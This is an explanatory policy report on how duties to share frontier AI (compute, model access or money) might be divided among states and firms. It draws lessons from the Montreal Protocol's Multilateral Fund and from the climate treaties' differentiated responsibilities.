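# Fair allocation of duties in international sharing of advanced AI technology

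## What would be shared, who holds it and who might owe it

Firms in the United States and China build the most capable artificial intelligence models, and most of the specialised chips that run them are in the United States. Other countries buy the technology, receive it as a gift or download what firms publish. Debate about fair sharing concerns how any obligation to give others some of the technology should be divided among the states and firms that hold it, and what recipient states should promise in return.

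Suppose the health ministry of a low-income country wants a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence, to help nurses in rural clinics assess symptoms and write up patient records in local languages. The ministry has no data centre. It can pay a foreign firm for access to a model over the internet, but then the records leave the country and the firm sets the price. It can ask for chips, but it would also need electricity, a building and engineers. Or it can ask for money and spend it on the model or on more nurses. These requests go to different givers and require them to give up different things.

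### Resources, access and money

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), covers the options most fully. It defines benefit sharing as efforts to support and speed up international access to AI's economic and wider social benefits. It sorts the options by what is shared: resources for building AI, access to finished systems, or financial proceeds.

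The resources are compute (the processing power that trains and runs models), data, skilled people and knowledge of how to train a model. Compute is the expensive part. AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each and demand exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026), an introduction to AI chips from a research group that tracks the industry. Giving a chip to the ministry therefore means that some paying customer goes without. Givers can spend less by lending compute. Dennis and colleagues describe a shared pool that many states would fund together, as they do the particle physics laboratory CERN, and subsidised time on commercial cloud servers. The provider can increase, reduce or end cloud time at will, which suits the giver but puts the ministry at risk of losing access.

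A country that wants to build its own systems gains most from resources, since compute can train a new model, adapt an old one or run an application. But chips are of little use to a ministry without engineers, and engineers often leave. By one count that Dennis and colleagues cite, only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India stayed there in 2022. Sharing resources also carries the highest security risk, because a group with enough chips and skill can train a model without safeguards. The report raises another objection, that moving resources away from the leading developers might slow progress at the frontier and so delay benefits for everyone, including the recipients. That objection holds only if the benefits of faster progress would have reached the recipients, which advocates of sharing doubt.

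Access to finished models comes at several levels. The ministry's staff can use an application such as a chatbot. Its programmers can use an API, an interface through which the ministry's own software sends requests to the firm's servers. Or the ministry can download the model weights, the numbers that a model has learned, and run them on machines it chooses. Serving a request uses compute, so a discount costs the firm money, though far less than giving the chips away, and the sums matter more to the buyer than to the firm. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, which over a year came to at least a fifth of average income per head in a low-income country. Moderate use of a leading API cost about $18 a month, or some 17% of monthly GDP per head in Ethiopia. The price of a given capability was already falling fast, so these figures show the scale of the problem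 only at that date.

Firms could charge less in poorer countries, as Netflix and Microsoft already do for other products, although customers elsewhere could pose as residents to get the discount. Governments of frontier states could also lend buyers the money. The Export-Import Bank of the United States did so between January 2020 and September 2023, authorising nearly $8 million for purchases of American AI, a very small sum for the industry.

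The security risk of access depends on its grade. A firm that serves a model through an API can see the requests, refuse some of them and cut off a user. It loses these controls once others have the weights, because anyone with a copy can run it, retrain it and remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall it. Dennis and colleagues class published weights as a form of access, but the weights are just as much a resource for building. The ministry's engineers could adapt a downloaded model to a local language and keep the patient records in the country, if they had the compute to run it.

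Money is the simplest benefit to transfer, but it may be the hardest to get anyone to give. Under the Windfall Clause, a 2019 proposal, an AI company would promise in advance to donate part of its profits above some very high threshold, such as a noticeable fraction of world output. Governments could instead tax AI profits and enlarge their aid budgets, or a public body could buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends internationally. The giver knows exactly how much it is giving up, the recipient can spend the money on whatever it needs most, and the transfer creates little security risk unless someone uses it to buy chips. But the record of foreign aid is not encouraging. In 2023, only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN target of 0.7% of national income. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Clare, Manning and Dennis's summary of their full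 report of the same title, argues that money also does nothing directly for a country that objects to depending on foreign models. It considers access "relatively tractable" by comparison, as long as it is governed carefully enough to prevent misuse.

### Who holds the technology in late 2026

The strongest models available to the public come from three American firms: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best models with downloadable weights are Chinese and are some months behind. The leading firms also keep stronger models in-house, so a duty to provide "access to frontier AI" could cover either the models on sale or those the firms' own staff use. The health ministry would presumably be content with the models on sale, but a state worried about falling behind in military or scientific power might not be.

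Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, which leaves about 18% for all other countries. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute, wherever it was located, at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, as Epoch AI calculates from data on chip purchases. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2026) reports that the United States hosts 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, and that a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip.

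A duty to share chips or profits would for now fall almost entirely on the United States, while a duty to share models could fall on both the United States and China. China is a frontier state by the quality of its models, but it has little compute to spare. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as the American chip designer Nvidia in 2026. China also has little AI revenue to redistribute, as its six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI. Within the United States, different duties would fall on different companies. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that most AI compute probably does not go to the laboratories that train the leading models, so a duty to share compute would mainly concern the big cloud companies, and a duty to share access would mainly concern the model developers.

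AI use and AI ownership are distributed differently across countries. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in the quarter, based on the company's own usage data, corrected for device market share and internet penetration. The United Arab Emirates ranked first at 70.1%, Singapore second at 63.4% and the United States 21st at 31.3%. A rich country with widespread internet access can evidently use a lot of AI without building the leading models.

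Most countries are neither. Microsoft groups them into a Global North and a Global South, roughly the richer and the poorer countries:

| | First half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 15.1% | 17.8% | 18.8% |
| Global North | 22.9% | 27.5% | 28.8% |
| Global South | 13.1% | 15.4% | 16.2% |

The last column comes from IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news summary of Microsoft's next report. Microsoft describes the gap as widening, and it did grow from 9.8 to 12.6 percentage points. But the ratio hardly changed: people in the North were about 1.75 times as likely as people in the South to use AI in early 2025, and about 1.78 times as likely a year later. Use is therefore growing at nearly the same proportional rate in both groups, and the South is not catching up.

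This is some evidence against the suggestion, which Dennis and colleagues take seriously, that deliberate sharing may be redundant because markets will spread the benefits anyway. It is not decisive, since a year is short and the figures count anyone who used a chatbot even once in a quarter. The figures also point to obstacles that no AI firm controls. Free access to a model would not help a clinic with no internet connection, for example, and about 66% of people in the South have internet access, against 90% in the North. Basic digital skills are also less common in the South, where 48% of people have them, against 70% in the North.

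### Which parties a duty would bind

An agreement would involve at least three kinds of party. Frontier states host the firms, chips or data centres behind the leading models. Frontier firms develop those models or supply the chips. Recipient states obtain the technology from abroad, and they range from a Gulf monarchy that can pay in full to a country whose clinics lack electricity. They also want different things. At a UN Security Council session in September 2026, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, objected to developing countries becoming "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere", according to a Reuters story carried by Dunya News, *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026). Cheap access to a foreign model would not answer her objection, though it would satisfy a health ministry.

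The split between states and firms matters because firms have the technology and states make the treaties. A treaty binds the states that join it, and a company such as Nvidia cannot join. If the United States promised in a treaty to share AI, a ministry in a recipient country would not gain a claim against any American company. The US government would first have to turn its promise into national law, such as a statute requiring a discounted service for certain countries, a licence condition, or a tax that pays into a fund. Regulators and courts could then enforce that law against the firm. Courts in some countries apply treaties directly, but a clause addressed to governments still gives them little to enforce against a company. A government unwilling to compel its firms could also buy access at the market price and pass it on, which would move the cost from shareholders to taxpayers.

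The other route is a contract, in which a firm promises to supply something to an international body or a foreign government, normally in return for some benefit. If the firm fails to deliver, that body or government can go to court or arbitration.

Relying on national law also raises the question of which nation's law applies. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, distinguish the positions in the AI supply chain that a country holds through firms with headquarters there from those it holds through activity on its territory. Switzerland holds nine positions through firms with headquarters there but only one through activity on its territory. Vietnam holds one through its own firms and four through activity on its territory, including chip assembly and testing. Liu and Turobov stress that neither link alone establishes government control. The ministry's model might belong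 to a Californian firm and run in a third country on chips from Taiwan. The US government could order the firm to offer the service, and the third country could regulate the building where the model runs, but each might be able to obstruct what the other had promised.

### Duty, aid, trade and pledge

If the ministry does get its model, whether anyone owed it can be judged by what would follow if the supply stopped. If the ministry is buying access, that is trade, and the firm must honour the contract until it ends but may then double the price. If a foreign government is paying, that is aid, which the donor can end in its next budget. If a firm has announced free access for clinics, that is a pledge, and breaking it would hurt the firm's reputation but would not usually lead to a court case. If the giver has a duty, stopping would be a breach even if it no longer wished to give, and somebody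 would be entitled to complain.

By this test, most existing promises to share AI or its benefits are not duties. The American government's promise in 2024 of $100 million for AI capacity and access in developing countries was aid. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 names "shared benefits" as a principle, and OpenAI's charter puts "broadly distributed benefits" first, but both are pledges. OpenAI initially went further by capping its investors' returns and assigning anything above the cap to a non-profit. By the time of the GovAI report, the press was reporting that the company planned to abandon that structure to attract investment. Dennis and colleagues conclude that firms are more likely to keep such promises if they are legally binding from the outset, as contractual duties agreed before much money is at stake.

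No treaty appears to oblige any state or firm to share frontier AI specifically. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) lists the absence of shared international norms on access among the main obstacles to sharing, alongside security controls and the dominance of private firms. It is an opinion article, not a legal survey, but it is consistent with the other evidence. The nearest rules are general. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a 1966 UN treaty, recognises everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and commits its parties to international assistance and cooperation. It does not specify which technology should be shared, how much or by whom, and the United States has signed but never ratified it. The World Trade Organization's patent agreement comes closer, with a clause on technology transfer to the poorest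 countries, though the clause is not specific to AI.

A new duty would need a rule for dividing it among very unequal parties. Environmental treaties have mostly used differentiated responsibility, the principle that all parties share an aim but have different obligations, depending on their contribution to the problem and their means.

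## The ozone treaty: a fund for the extra costs of poorer states

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 applies this principle in unusual detail. Its parties agreed to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), cheap chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, insulating foam and aerosol cans, did the most damage. Industry replaced them partly with HCFCs, which damage ozone less, and with HFCs, which don't damage it but strongly warm the climate. The parties therefore added HFCs to the treaty in 2016 through the Kigali Amendment. Poorer parties have to cut the same substances as richer ones, but they may do it later, and the richer parties pay for much of the poorer parties' cuts.

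### More time for poorer countries

Article 5 of the protocol, as published by the UN's Ozone Secretariat, defines the poorer group. A developing country qualified if it used less than 0.3 kilograms per head per year of the first substances on the treaty's list, mainly CFCs, when it joined or at any time before 1999. Qualifying thus depended on both a country's means and its part in the problem. These "Article 5 parties" could delay the original cuts by ten years, but had to keep their annual consumption below 0.3 kilograms per head during the delay.

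Substances that the parties added later have their own timetables. Article 5 parties had to freeze their use of HCFCs in 2013, then cut it by 10% in 2015, 35% in 2020 and 67.5% in 2025. They must end it in 2030, apart from a small allowance for uses such as servicing old equipment. Most Article 5 parties may keep their use of HFCs at its starting level until 2028 and must cut it to 20% of that level by 2045. The parties may let some countries start four years later.

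Article 5 also states that the capacity of these countries to comply "will depend upon" the money and technology that other articles promise them. Recipients of technology rarely obtain this link between compliance and help. If a country has done everything practicable and still cannot comply because that help was inadequate, it may notify the Secretariat in writing. The parties then decide at their next meeting what to do, and until they decide, nobody may start non-compliance proceedings against the country. The notice does not cancel the country's obligations, but it gives donors a reason to pay, since CFCs damage the ozone layer wherever they come from.

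### From a banned chemical to a grant

The money comes mainly from the Multilateral Fund, which the parties agreed to create in 1990. Under Article 10, the Fund and any related arrangements must "meet all agreed incremental costs" of Article 5 parties. An incremental cost is the extra cost to a country of meeting an obligation rather than not meeting it. Because these costs must be "agreed", a country cannot decide on its own how much it will receive. Contributions must come on top of other aid, and the Fund does not pay for anything another international fund has already covered.

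The parties adopted a list of costs that qualify for funding. According to Seidel, Ye and Andersen (2015), in *Technological Change in the Production Sector Under the Montreal Protocol*, those for chemical producers include the costs of converting a plant, closing it early, building a new one for the substitute, importing the substitute, and acquiring patents and designs and paying royalties, as well as higher running costs for a limited period. The Fund should choose the most cost-effective option while taking account of the country's industrial strategy, and Seidel and colleagues regard balancing the two as one of the Fund's hardest tasks.

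A hypothetical refrigerator factory in an Article 5 country uses 80 tonnes of CFCs a year, at $2 a kilogram. The substitute costs $7 a kilogram and needs different equipment. The factory had planned to spend $200,000 on new machines anyway, and the Fund agrees to cover one year of higher chemical costs.

| Invented example | With the treaty | Without the treaty | Incremental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
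| Equipment | $900,000 | $200,000 | $700,000 |
| Technology licence | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 |
| Training and trials | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 |
| Chemicals for one year | $560,000 | $160,000 | $400,000 |
| Total | $1,660,000 | $360,000 | $1,300,000 |

If a company from a donor country owned a quarter of the factory, the Fund might deduct a quarter of the total and grant $975,000, or about $12 for each kilogram of annual CFC use that the project ends. The middle column is the most open to dispute, because it describes something that will never happen. The owner gains by claiming that it had planned no new machines, and the Fund has to judge whether that is true.

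To apply, the government works with an agency such as the World Bank or the UN Development Programme. The cover sheet of *Project Proposal for the Multilateral Fund*, by the UN's industrial development agency, UNIDO, lists the sector's use of ozone-depleting chemicals and the project's impact, duration, economic life, total cost and ownership. The proposal goes to the Fund's Executive Committee, which has seven members from Article 5 parties and seven from other parties. If the committee approves the grant, the agency helps the factory buy and install the equipment, and the Fund pays out the money with the recipient government's consent.

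Closing chemical plants was a much larger undertaking. The committee approved $150 million for China in 1999 and $82 million for India in 2000, as part of $275 million for ending CFC production in five countries by 2010. Seidel and colleagues report that it based these sums on the cost of shutting plants early, after considering factors such as foreign ownership and exports to richer countries. Governments had some freedom in how they spent the money. China gave $17 million to a company in Xi'an to build a factory using the company's own patents, so the Fund helped a recipient country become a producer of HFC-134a, the main substitute in refrigeration.

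Some plants had switched from CFCs to HCFCs with the Fund's help and then had to give up HCFCs too. A long dispute followed over whether donors should pay for the second switch. India's agreement ruled out further money for its converted CFC plants even if the treaty changed. In 2007 the parties brought the HCFC deadlines forward and told the committee to revise its rules on second conversions, but by 2015 it had still not agreed on guidelines for chemical plants. It nonetheless approved $385 million over 17 years to end HCFC production in China.

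### Who pays and who decides

Donors split the cost by the UN scale of assessments, which divides the UN's regular budget mainly according to national income. A donor that once made large amounts of CFCs therefore pays no more than an equally rich one that made none. Past use helped decide which developing countries received extra time, but it does not affect donors' shares.

The parties decide the budget and each donor's percentage by consensus if they can. If they cannot, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes cast, including a majority of the Article 5 parties voting and a majority of the others. Without these separate majorities, the recipients, who outnumber the donors, could set the donors' contributions themselves. The rule also stops the donors from changing the terms alone.

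The size of the fund has been in dispute from the start. India wanted $1 billion, but Western countries offered $240 million for 1991 to 1993, with more to follow, according to an opinion article in The Hindu. By 2010 total pledges had reached $2.7 billion. In November 2026 the parties met in Kigali and agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029. According to the Ozone Secretariat, $360 million of this is new contributions and $335 million is carried over from earlier years.

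The treaty's expert panel had estimated the need at $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), a news report from the talks. The package therefore covers 41% to 57% of the estimate, and the new money only 21% to 29%. The Secretariat calls the support "adequate", but many delegates disagreed, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026). The carried-over money suggests that something besides a lack of cash also held projects back. Still, the amount required to meet "all agreed" costs is not fixed until the donors consent to it.

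The phase-out has been very successful. By the Ozone Secretariat's count, the parties have eliminated 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. According to the Secretariat's briefing note *Kigali Amendment* (2026), world production and use of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, and almost all parties have met their first HFC targets. The Fund has approved $174.5 million for first-stage HFC plans in 91 countries.

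It is harder to say how much of this the Fund achieved, because many of the solutions were cheap. Seidel and colleagues cite an estimate that other fluorocarbons, such as HCFCs and HFCs, replaced only 15% of the ozone-depleting substances. Industry dealt with the rest by recycling, repairing leaks or switching to unrelated methods, such as blowing foam with water. Few of these methods were patented, so they also limited what owners of patented substitutes could charge.

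### Firms that would not license on acceptable terms

The Fund could pay for patented technology only if the owner would sell it. Article 10A requires each party to take "every practicable step" so that the best substitutes reach Article 5 parties quickly and "under fair and most favourable conditions". This duty binds governments, not the chemical companies that owned the patents. According to The Hindu, India distrusted the promise during the negotiations and tried to make technology transfer mandatory.

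Indian firms ran into the problem when they sought a licence to make HFC-134a. The foreign owner offered to sell the technology for a very high fee, form a joint venture in which the Indian firm held a minority stake, or grant a licence that limited exports. The firms accepted none of these terms. The South Centre (2013), a policy organisation of developing countries, puts the fee at $25 million. *A case of myopia?*, an article in the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth, gives the same figure and cites estimates that the technology cost no more than $8 million. Patent owners normally charge more than cost, so the gap alone does not prove that the company was unwilling to sell. The conditions on ownership and exports are better evidence that it wanted to avoid creating a competitor.

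South Korean firms had similar trouble with HFC-134a and an HCFC used in foam. According to a study that the South Centre quotes, they took the fees as a sign that the owners did not intend to transfer the technology. Many of the agreements that Korean firms signed with Japanese and American partners banned exports and required the firms to share any improvements. The American owner of a fire-fighting chemical offered Indian firms joint ventures under its own majority control but refused to license wholly Indian-owned companies. These accounts reflect the buyers' side, and the South Centre takes them from earlier studies.

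Seidel and colleagues conclude that patents had little effect on the phase-out as a whole. Companies developed their own ways of making HFC-134a, and the number of factories grew. By 2015 it cost about $7 a kilogram, slightly more than double the real price of CFCs in the 1980s. Producers and officials had predicted three to eight times the price of CFCs. By then about half the world's output came from Article 5 parties, mostly China, and one Indian company had become a producer. But production in those countries only began to grow around 2005, after the first patents had expired, and Seidel and colleagues cannot tell whether patents or weak demand caused the delay. Both conclusions may be right, since countries could meet their targets by buying the substitute at an affordable price, while firms that wanted to make it themselves had to wait.

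Sources also disagree about whether the Fund paid for licences. Down To Earth says the Fund does not cover the high cost of patents and royalties, yet the official list of costs includes both. The Fund has paid for licences explicitly in only a few cases. In most projects, either the patents had expired or the price of the equipment already included the fee. Seidel and Ye (2015), in *Patents and the Role of the Multilateral Fund*, recommend that estimates of the Fund's needs keep allowing for licence fees.

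The committee did find one way to bargain harder. When several projects in one country sought money to pay the same supplier for the same technology, it told the agencies to negotiate a single fee for the group wherever possible. Some patent owners also widened access voluntarily. The Japanese company Daikin opened some of its air-conditioning patents to Article 5 parties in 2011, and made 93 patents free to manufacturers everywhere in 2015. In the talks that led to the Kigali Amendment, India proposed that the protocol "shall ensure" the transfer of patented technology, but Article 10A still requires only practicable steps.

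### Trade bans on countries outside the treaty

The protocol also uses trade restrictions to put pressure on countries that stay out. Article 4 required parties to stop importing CFCs from non-parties in 1990 and to stop exporting CFCs to them in 1993. It also provided for bans on importing products that contain CFCs, such as refrigerators, from non-parties, and for a study of whether to restrict goods made with CFCs. Parties may not provide new subsidies for exporting equipment that would help a non-party make the controlled chemicals, but they may help it recycle or destroy the chemicals or develop substitutes. A non-party can avoid most of the trade bans if it follows the treaty's limits and reports its data.

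A country outside the treaty therefore risked losing supplies and export markets, and its factories could not easily profit from the cuts that others were making. Brack, in a chapter on the protocol's trade rules, notes that negotiators later disagreed about whether it mattered more to bring countries in or to stop production from moving outside. Breaking a promise of help carries no comparable penalty. GRID-Arendal's *Methodological and Technological issues in Technology Transfer*, an online edition of a report by the UN's climate science panel, cites the UN trade body's observation that a state suffers no consequence for abandoning such a promise. Article 5 partly compensates for this by letting recipients cite inadequate help.

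### AI has no list of substances and no phase-out

CFC production was concentrated in a few places, as AI is now. In 1986, 22 countries made CFCs, but large plants in developed countries accounted for roughly 95% of world output. Control of AI is even more concentrated, because TSMC dominates chip production. In both cases, a few states could supply the others or refuse to.

The ozone treaty, however, covers named chemicals that its parties can measure in kilograms. Scientists can also check national reports against measurements of the air, and they have found that reported emissions of one potent HFC do not match observed levels. Parties to an AI agreement would first have to decide whether to count chips, hours of compute or access to a model of some stated ability. They would soon need to revise any such list, and the ozone treaty's parties took 29 years to add HFCs to theirs.

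Incremental cost is harder still to apply to AI, because it measures only the extra amount a country spends to meet a treaty obligation. A health ministry that buys an AI model for its clinics would spend the same without the agreement, so there is no incremental cost to fund. That would change if the agreement required recipients to protect the technology. Suppose an ordinary data centre costs $10 million and one secure enough to hold valuable model weights costs $11.5 million. A fund modelled on the Montreal Protocol's would pay the extra $1.5 million and leave the country to pay the other $10 million, so it could finance safeguards but would not by itself widen access.

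Donors to the ozone fund are also paying for a task that should eventually end. A recipient of AI would want each new generation of models and chips, so the dispute over second conversions could recur each time.

The licensing disputes are a closer parallel. A public fund could offer to buy access from a frontier firm, but the firm might refuse or attach conditions that keep customers from becoming competitors. Firms that wanted to make HFC-134a could read the patent, wait for it to expire or invent another process. An AI firm can keep its weights and training methods secret, and a rival would need a great deal of compute to match them. Freely downloadable models offer a way around these barriers, much as unpatented methods did for CFCs, as long as developers keep publishing them.

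Recipients would also have less to bargain with in an AI agreement. Developing countries that kept using CFCs damaged the ozone layer above the donors, so the donors had reason to pay for their consent. A country that goes without AI mostly harms itself, so it would have comparable leverage only if frontier states needed something from it, such as controls on misuse or theft. Trade bans would work differently too. Countries that stayed out of the ozone treaty lost access to chemicals that the parties wanted them to give up anyway, whereas a country shut out of AI would lose the benefit that a sharing agreement is supposed to provide.

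## The climate treaties: differentiated duties and technology transfer

In 1992, five years after the Montreal Protocol, governments tried to divide duties in a similar way for greenhouse gases, which come from almost every power station, vehicle and farm. The United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) gave poorer countries lighter obligations and promised them money and technology. Unlike the Montreal Protocol, it grouped countries by name in lists attached to the treaty, and the parties have argued about those lists ever since.

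### What the 1992 convention requires

Under Article 3.1 of the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, parties should protect the climate according to their "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities", and developed countries "should take the lead". A state's duties therefore depend on both its part in the problem and its means. In the preamble, the parties note that most past and current emissions came from developed countries (United Nations, 1992). In 1992, these were also mostly the countries with the greatest means, so negotiators did not have to rank the two grounds. The United States accepted a leading role because of its wealth and expertise but denied that the principle made it liable for past emissions.

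Article 3.1 uses the word "should," which makes it a guide to the rest of the treaty. The firmer duties are in Article 4, and they depend on two lists. Annex I lists the developed countries, which are the 1992 members of the OECD, a club of mostly rich states, plus Russia and other formerly communist countries. These countries had to adopt policies to limit their emissions. Annex II lists only the OECD members, which also have a duty to help other countries with money and technology. Every other party has general duties, such as reporting its emissions.

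Article 4.3 requires the Annex II countries to provide "new and additional" money. The money must cover the full agreed cost of poorer countries' reports and the "agreed full incremental costs" of their other measures, including technology transfer. The idea of incremental cost comes from the ozone treaty. Article 4.3 does not set a total or each donor's share.

A separate clause on technology, Article 4.5, requires the Annex II countries to take "all practicable steps to promote, facilitate and finance, as appropriate" the transfer of clean technology or access to it (quoted in UNFCCC, 2009). They must also support developing countries' own ability to create technology (treaty extract reproduced by the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel). A government could satisfy much of this by paying for a training programme. The clause does not require it to force a company to license a patent, and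 "as appropriate" leaves it room to decide how much is enough.

Article 4.7 adds that how far developing countries carry out their commitments "will depend on" how far developed countries deliver money and technology. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) calls this wording "categorical", but it is weaker than the matching clause of the ozone treaty, which lets a country that lacks help give notice and hold off non-compliance proceedings. The climate convention has no such procedure. It also gave developing countries few measurable obligations, so for many years they had little to withhold if help did not arrive.

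### From Kyoto's list to self-set pledges

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 gave nearly 40 industrialised parties individual emissions targets, adding up to a cut of about 5% below 1990 levels over 2008 to 2012, and gave developing countries no new commitments. This strict differentiation by list kept out the United States, the largest industrialised emitter. Months before the Kyoto conference, the US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that bound developed countries but not developing ones. The Clinton administration signed the protocol without submitting it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. Canada later withdrew, and Japan and Russia refused targets for the second period. Countries could leave the list, but the other parties could not add a country without its consent.

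The Kyoto Protocol also loosened the duty on technology transfer. The IPCC's special report *Methodological and Technological Issues in Technology Transfer* points out that the protocol's clause begins with "Cooperate in" and applies to all parties, whereas the convention placed the burden on developed countries. The clause also puts more weight on private investment and on what developing countries do for themselves.

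The Paris Agreement of 2015 dropped the lists. Each party must prepare and maintain its own pledge, renew it every five years and pursue domestic measures to meet it, but is not required to achieve it. Developed countries "should" continue to lead by cutting emissions across their whole economies. An earlier version used "shall", which American negotiators noticed on the final day. A binding target would probably have needed the Senate's approval, and the secretariat changed the word as a technical correction.

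| | Emissions duties | Who owes money | Technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convention, 1992 | General duties for all, more for Annex I | Annex II countries | Annex II countries take "all practicable steps" |
| Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | Numerical targets for industrialised parties | Annex II countries | All parties cooperate |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | Each party sets its own pledge | "Developed country Parties", undefined | All parties strengthen cooperation |

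By letting countries set their own pledges, the Paris Agreement drew in nearly all of them, including China and India, which had no targets under the Kyoto Protocol. But the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) estimated in late 2025 that warming would reach 2.3 to 2.5°C even if every country kept its pledge, which exceeds the agreement's goal of well below 2°C. A technology-sharing agreement built on pledges could have a similar result, with many countries signing but each contributing what suits it.

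Article 10 of the Paris Agreement requires parties to "strengthen cooperative action on technology development and transfer" but sets no quantity or deadline. Support for developing countries "shall be provided", but the article does not specify who must provide it. The agreement does not mention patents.

### A court opinion and an American withdrawal

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, gave an advisory opinion on what states owe each other over climate change. Such opinions are not binding, but governments and other courts give them considerable weight. The court found that customary law, the unwritten law that binds states whatever treaties they have joined, requires them to prevent significant harm to the climate and to cooperate. It treated differentiated responsibility as a guiding principle for the climate treaties and expected more of states with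 greater means. It also held that developed countries' duty to provide finance under the Paris Agreement is legally binding, even though the agreement sets no amount.

The United States is leaving the treaties. President Trump ordered a second withdrawal from the Paris Agreement on his first day back in office, and it took effect in January 2026. That month he also directed the government to leave the 1992 convention. Withdrawal from the convention takes effect one year after the UN receives formal notice, so the United States cannot be out before January 2027. On the court's reasoning, it would still have duties under customary law after that. But customary law contains no list of donors or schedule of payments, and the court cannot hear a case against the United States unless the United States consents.

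A donor can leave the climate treaties without losing supplies or export markets, whereas a country outside the ozone treaty lost access to them. The United States has most of the world's AI compute, so it would be the main donor in any comparable AI deal. If that deal offered only obligations, the United States could leave it just as easily.

### Countries that grew rich and stayed "developing"

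Annex II still lists the OECD's 1992 members, with small changes. South Korea joined the OECD in 1996 and Chile and Israel joined in 2010, but none of them is in Annex I or Annex II. Singapore, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates count as developing countries, although their incomes per head are among the highest in the world. China also counts as a developing country, although it has been the largest emitter for about two decades. Ukraine, which is far poorer than any of these countries except China, is in Annex I.

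The lists froze because Article 4.2 required the parties to review the annexes by the end of 1998 but allowed a change only with the approval of the country concerned, and a country gains little by volunteering for heavier duties. Malta and Cyprus did ask to join Annex I, but both were members of the European Union, and most other members were already on the list. Turkey, which had started on both lists as an OECD member, persuaded the parties to remove it from Annex II after years of lobbying.

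Developing countries have serious reasons for defending the old division. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so the emissions of the early industrial powers still warm the planet, even as emissions grow elsewhere. India's emissions per person remain well below those of most Annex II countries. Many governments also suspect that donors want to reopen the lists to pay less, and the donors' record on finance has not eased that suspicion.

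The argument from past emissions also counts against a list fixed in 1992. Roughly half of all carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have occurred since about 1990, and a large part of these came from countries outside the annexes. If responsibility depends on emissions, it must change as the sources of emissions change. This is a reason to add countries to the list of donors, but not to excuse the original ones. The International Court of Justice took a compatible view, observing that a state's status as developed or developing is not static and depends on its current circumstances.

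In practice, newly rich countries have preferred to contribute voluntarily rather than accept a duty to do so. China said in 2024 that it had provided and mobilised 177 billion yuan, about $24 billion, in climate finance for other developing countries since 2016. It describes this as voluntary cooperation among developing countries, so it can stop at any time.

A list of "frontier AI states" would go out of date much faster. Countries took decades to move up the income rankings, but a few very large data centres can change the distribution of compute in two or three years. An agreement could avoid the problem with the annexes by defining frontier states with a test instead of naming them. The test might, for example, cover any state that hosts more than 5% of the world's AI compute or whose firms earn more than 5% of the world's AI revenue. An independent body would reapply the test on fixed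 dates, and a state's duties would change with the result, whether or not the state approved. The UN already keeps a list of this type for the least developed countries. It reviews the list every three years against published thresholds for income, health and education, and economic vulnerability, and several countries have left it after a transition period.

No single test would suit every duty. If states shared duties in proportion to their compute, the United States would bear most of them and China a small part, but a measure of model quality would give China a much larger share. The date of measurement also matters. South Korea and Singapore are still in the ozone treaty's group of developing countries because its numerical test covered only consumption before 1999.

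A moving test would give a state close to the threshold a reason to under-report its chips, and its firms could put data centres abroad while bringing the profits home. Governments may also refuse to agree to duties when they cannot know how large those duties will become. A few years' notice before new duties start, and a ceiling on each state's contribution, would make the risk easier to accept.

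### The hundred-billion-dollar promise

At the Copenhagen summit of 2009, developed countries pledged to mobilise $100 billion a year for developing countries by 2020, from public and private sources. They did not divide the sum among themselves, so no single country had broken a promise when they missed the goal. The OECD, which tracks the donors' contributions, counted $83.3 billion for 2020. BSS/AFP (2026) report that the OECD's total first passed the goal in 2022, two years late, at $115.9 billion, then rose to $132.8 billion in 2023 and $136.7 billion in 2024. The 2024 increase came from private finance, which grew by a third to $30.5 billion, while public finance fell by 2.6% to $101.6 billion.

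Whether these totals show that donors kept the promise depends on what counts. Donors report loans at face value, so a $50 million loan that a country repays with interest adds as much to the total as a $50 million grant. Oxfam counted only the benefit to the recipient and estimated that the 2022 total was really worth no more than about $35 billion. The parties have also never agreed on a baseline for "new and additional" money, so a donor can relabel part of its existing aid. The widest gap between two official counts appeared in 2015, when the OECD reported about $62 billion for the previous year and India's finance ministry replied that the only solid figure was the $2.2 billion that special climate funds had paid out. India's definition was extremely narrow, but nothing in the convention contradicted it. In early 2026, the parties' own finance committee was working through drafts of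 its third progress report on the goal, according to Bomzan (2026), in *UNFCCC's Standing Committee on Finance deliberates on key climate finance reports*.

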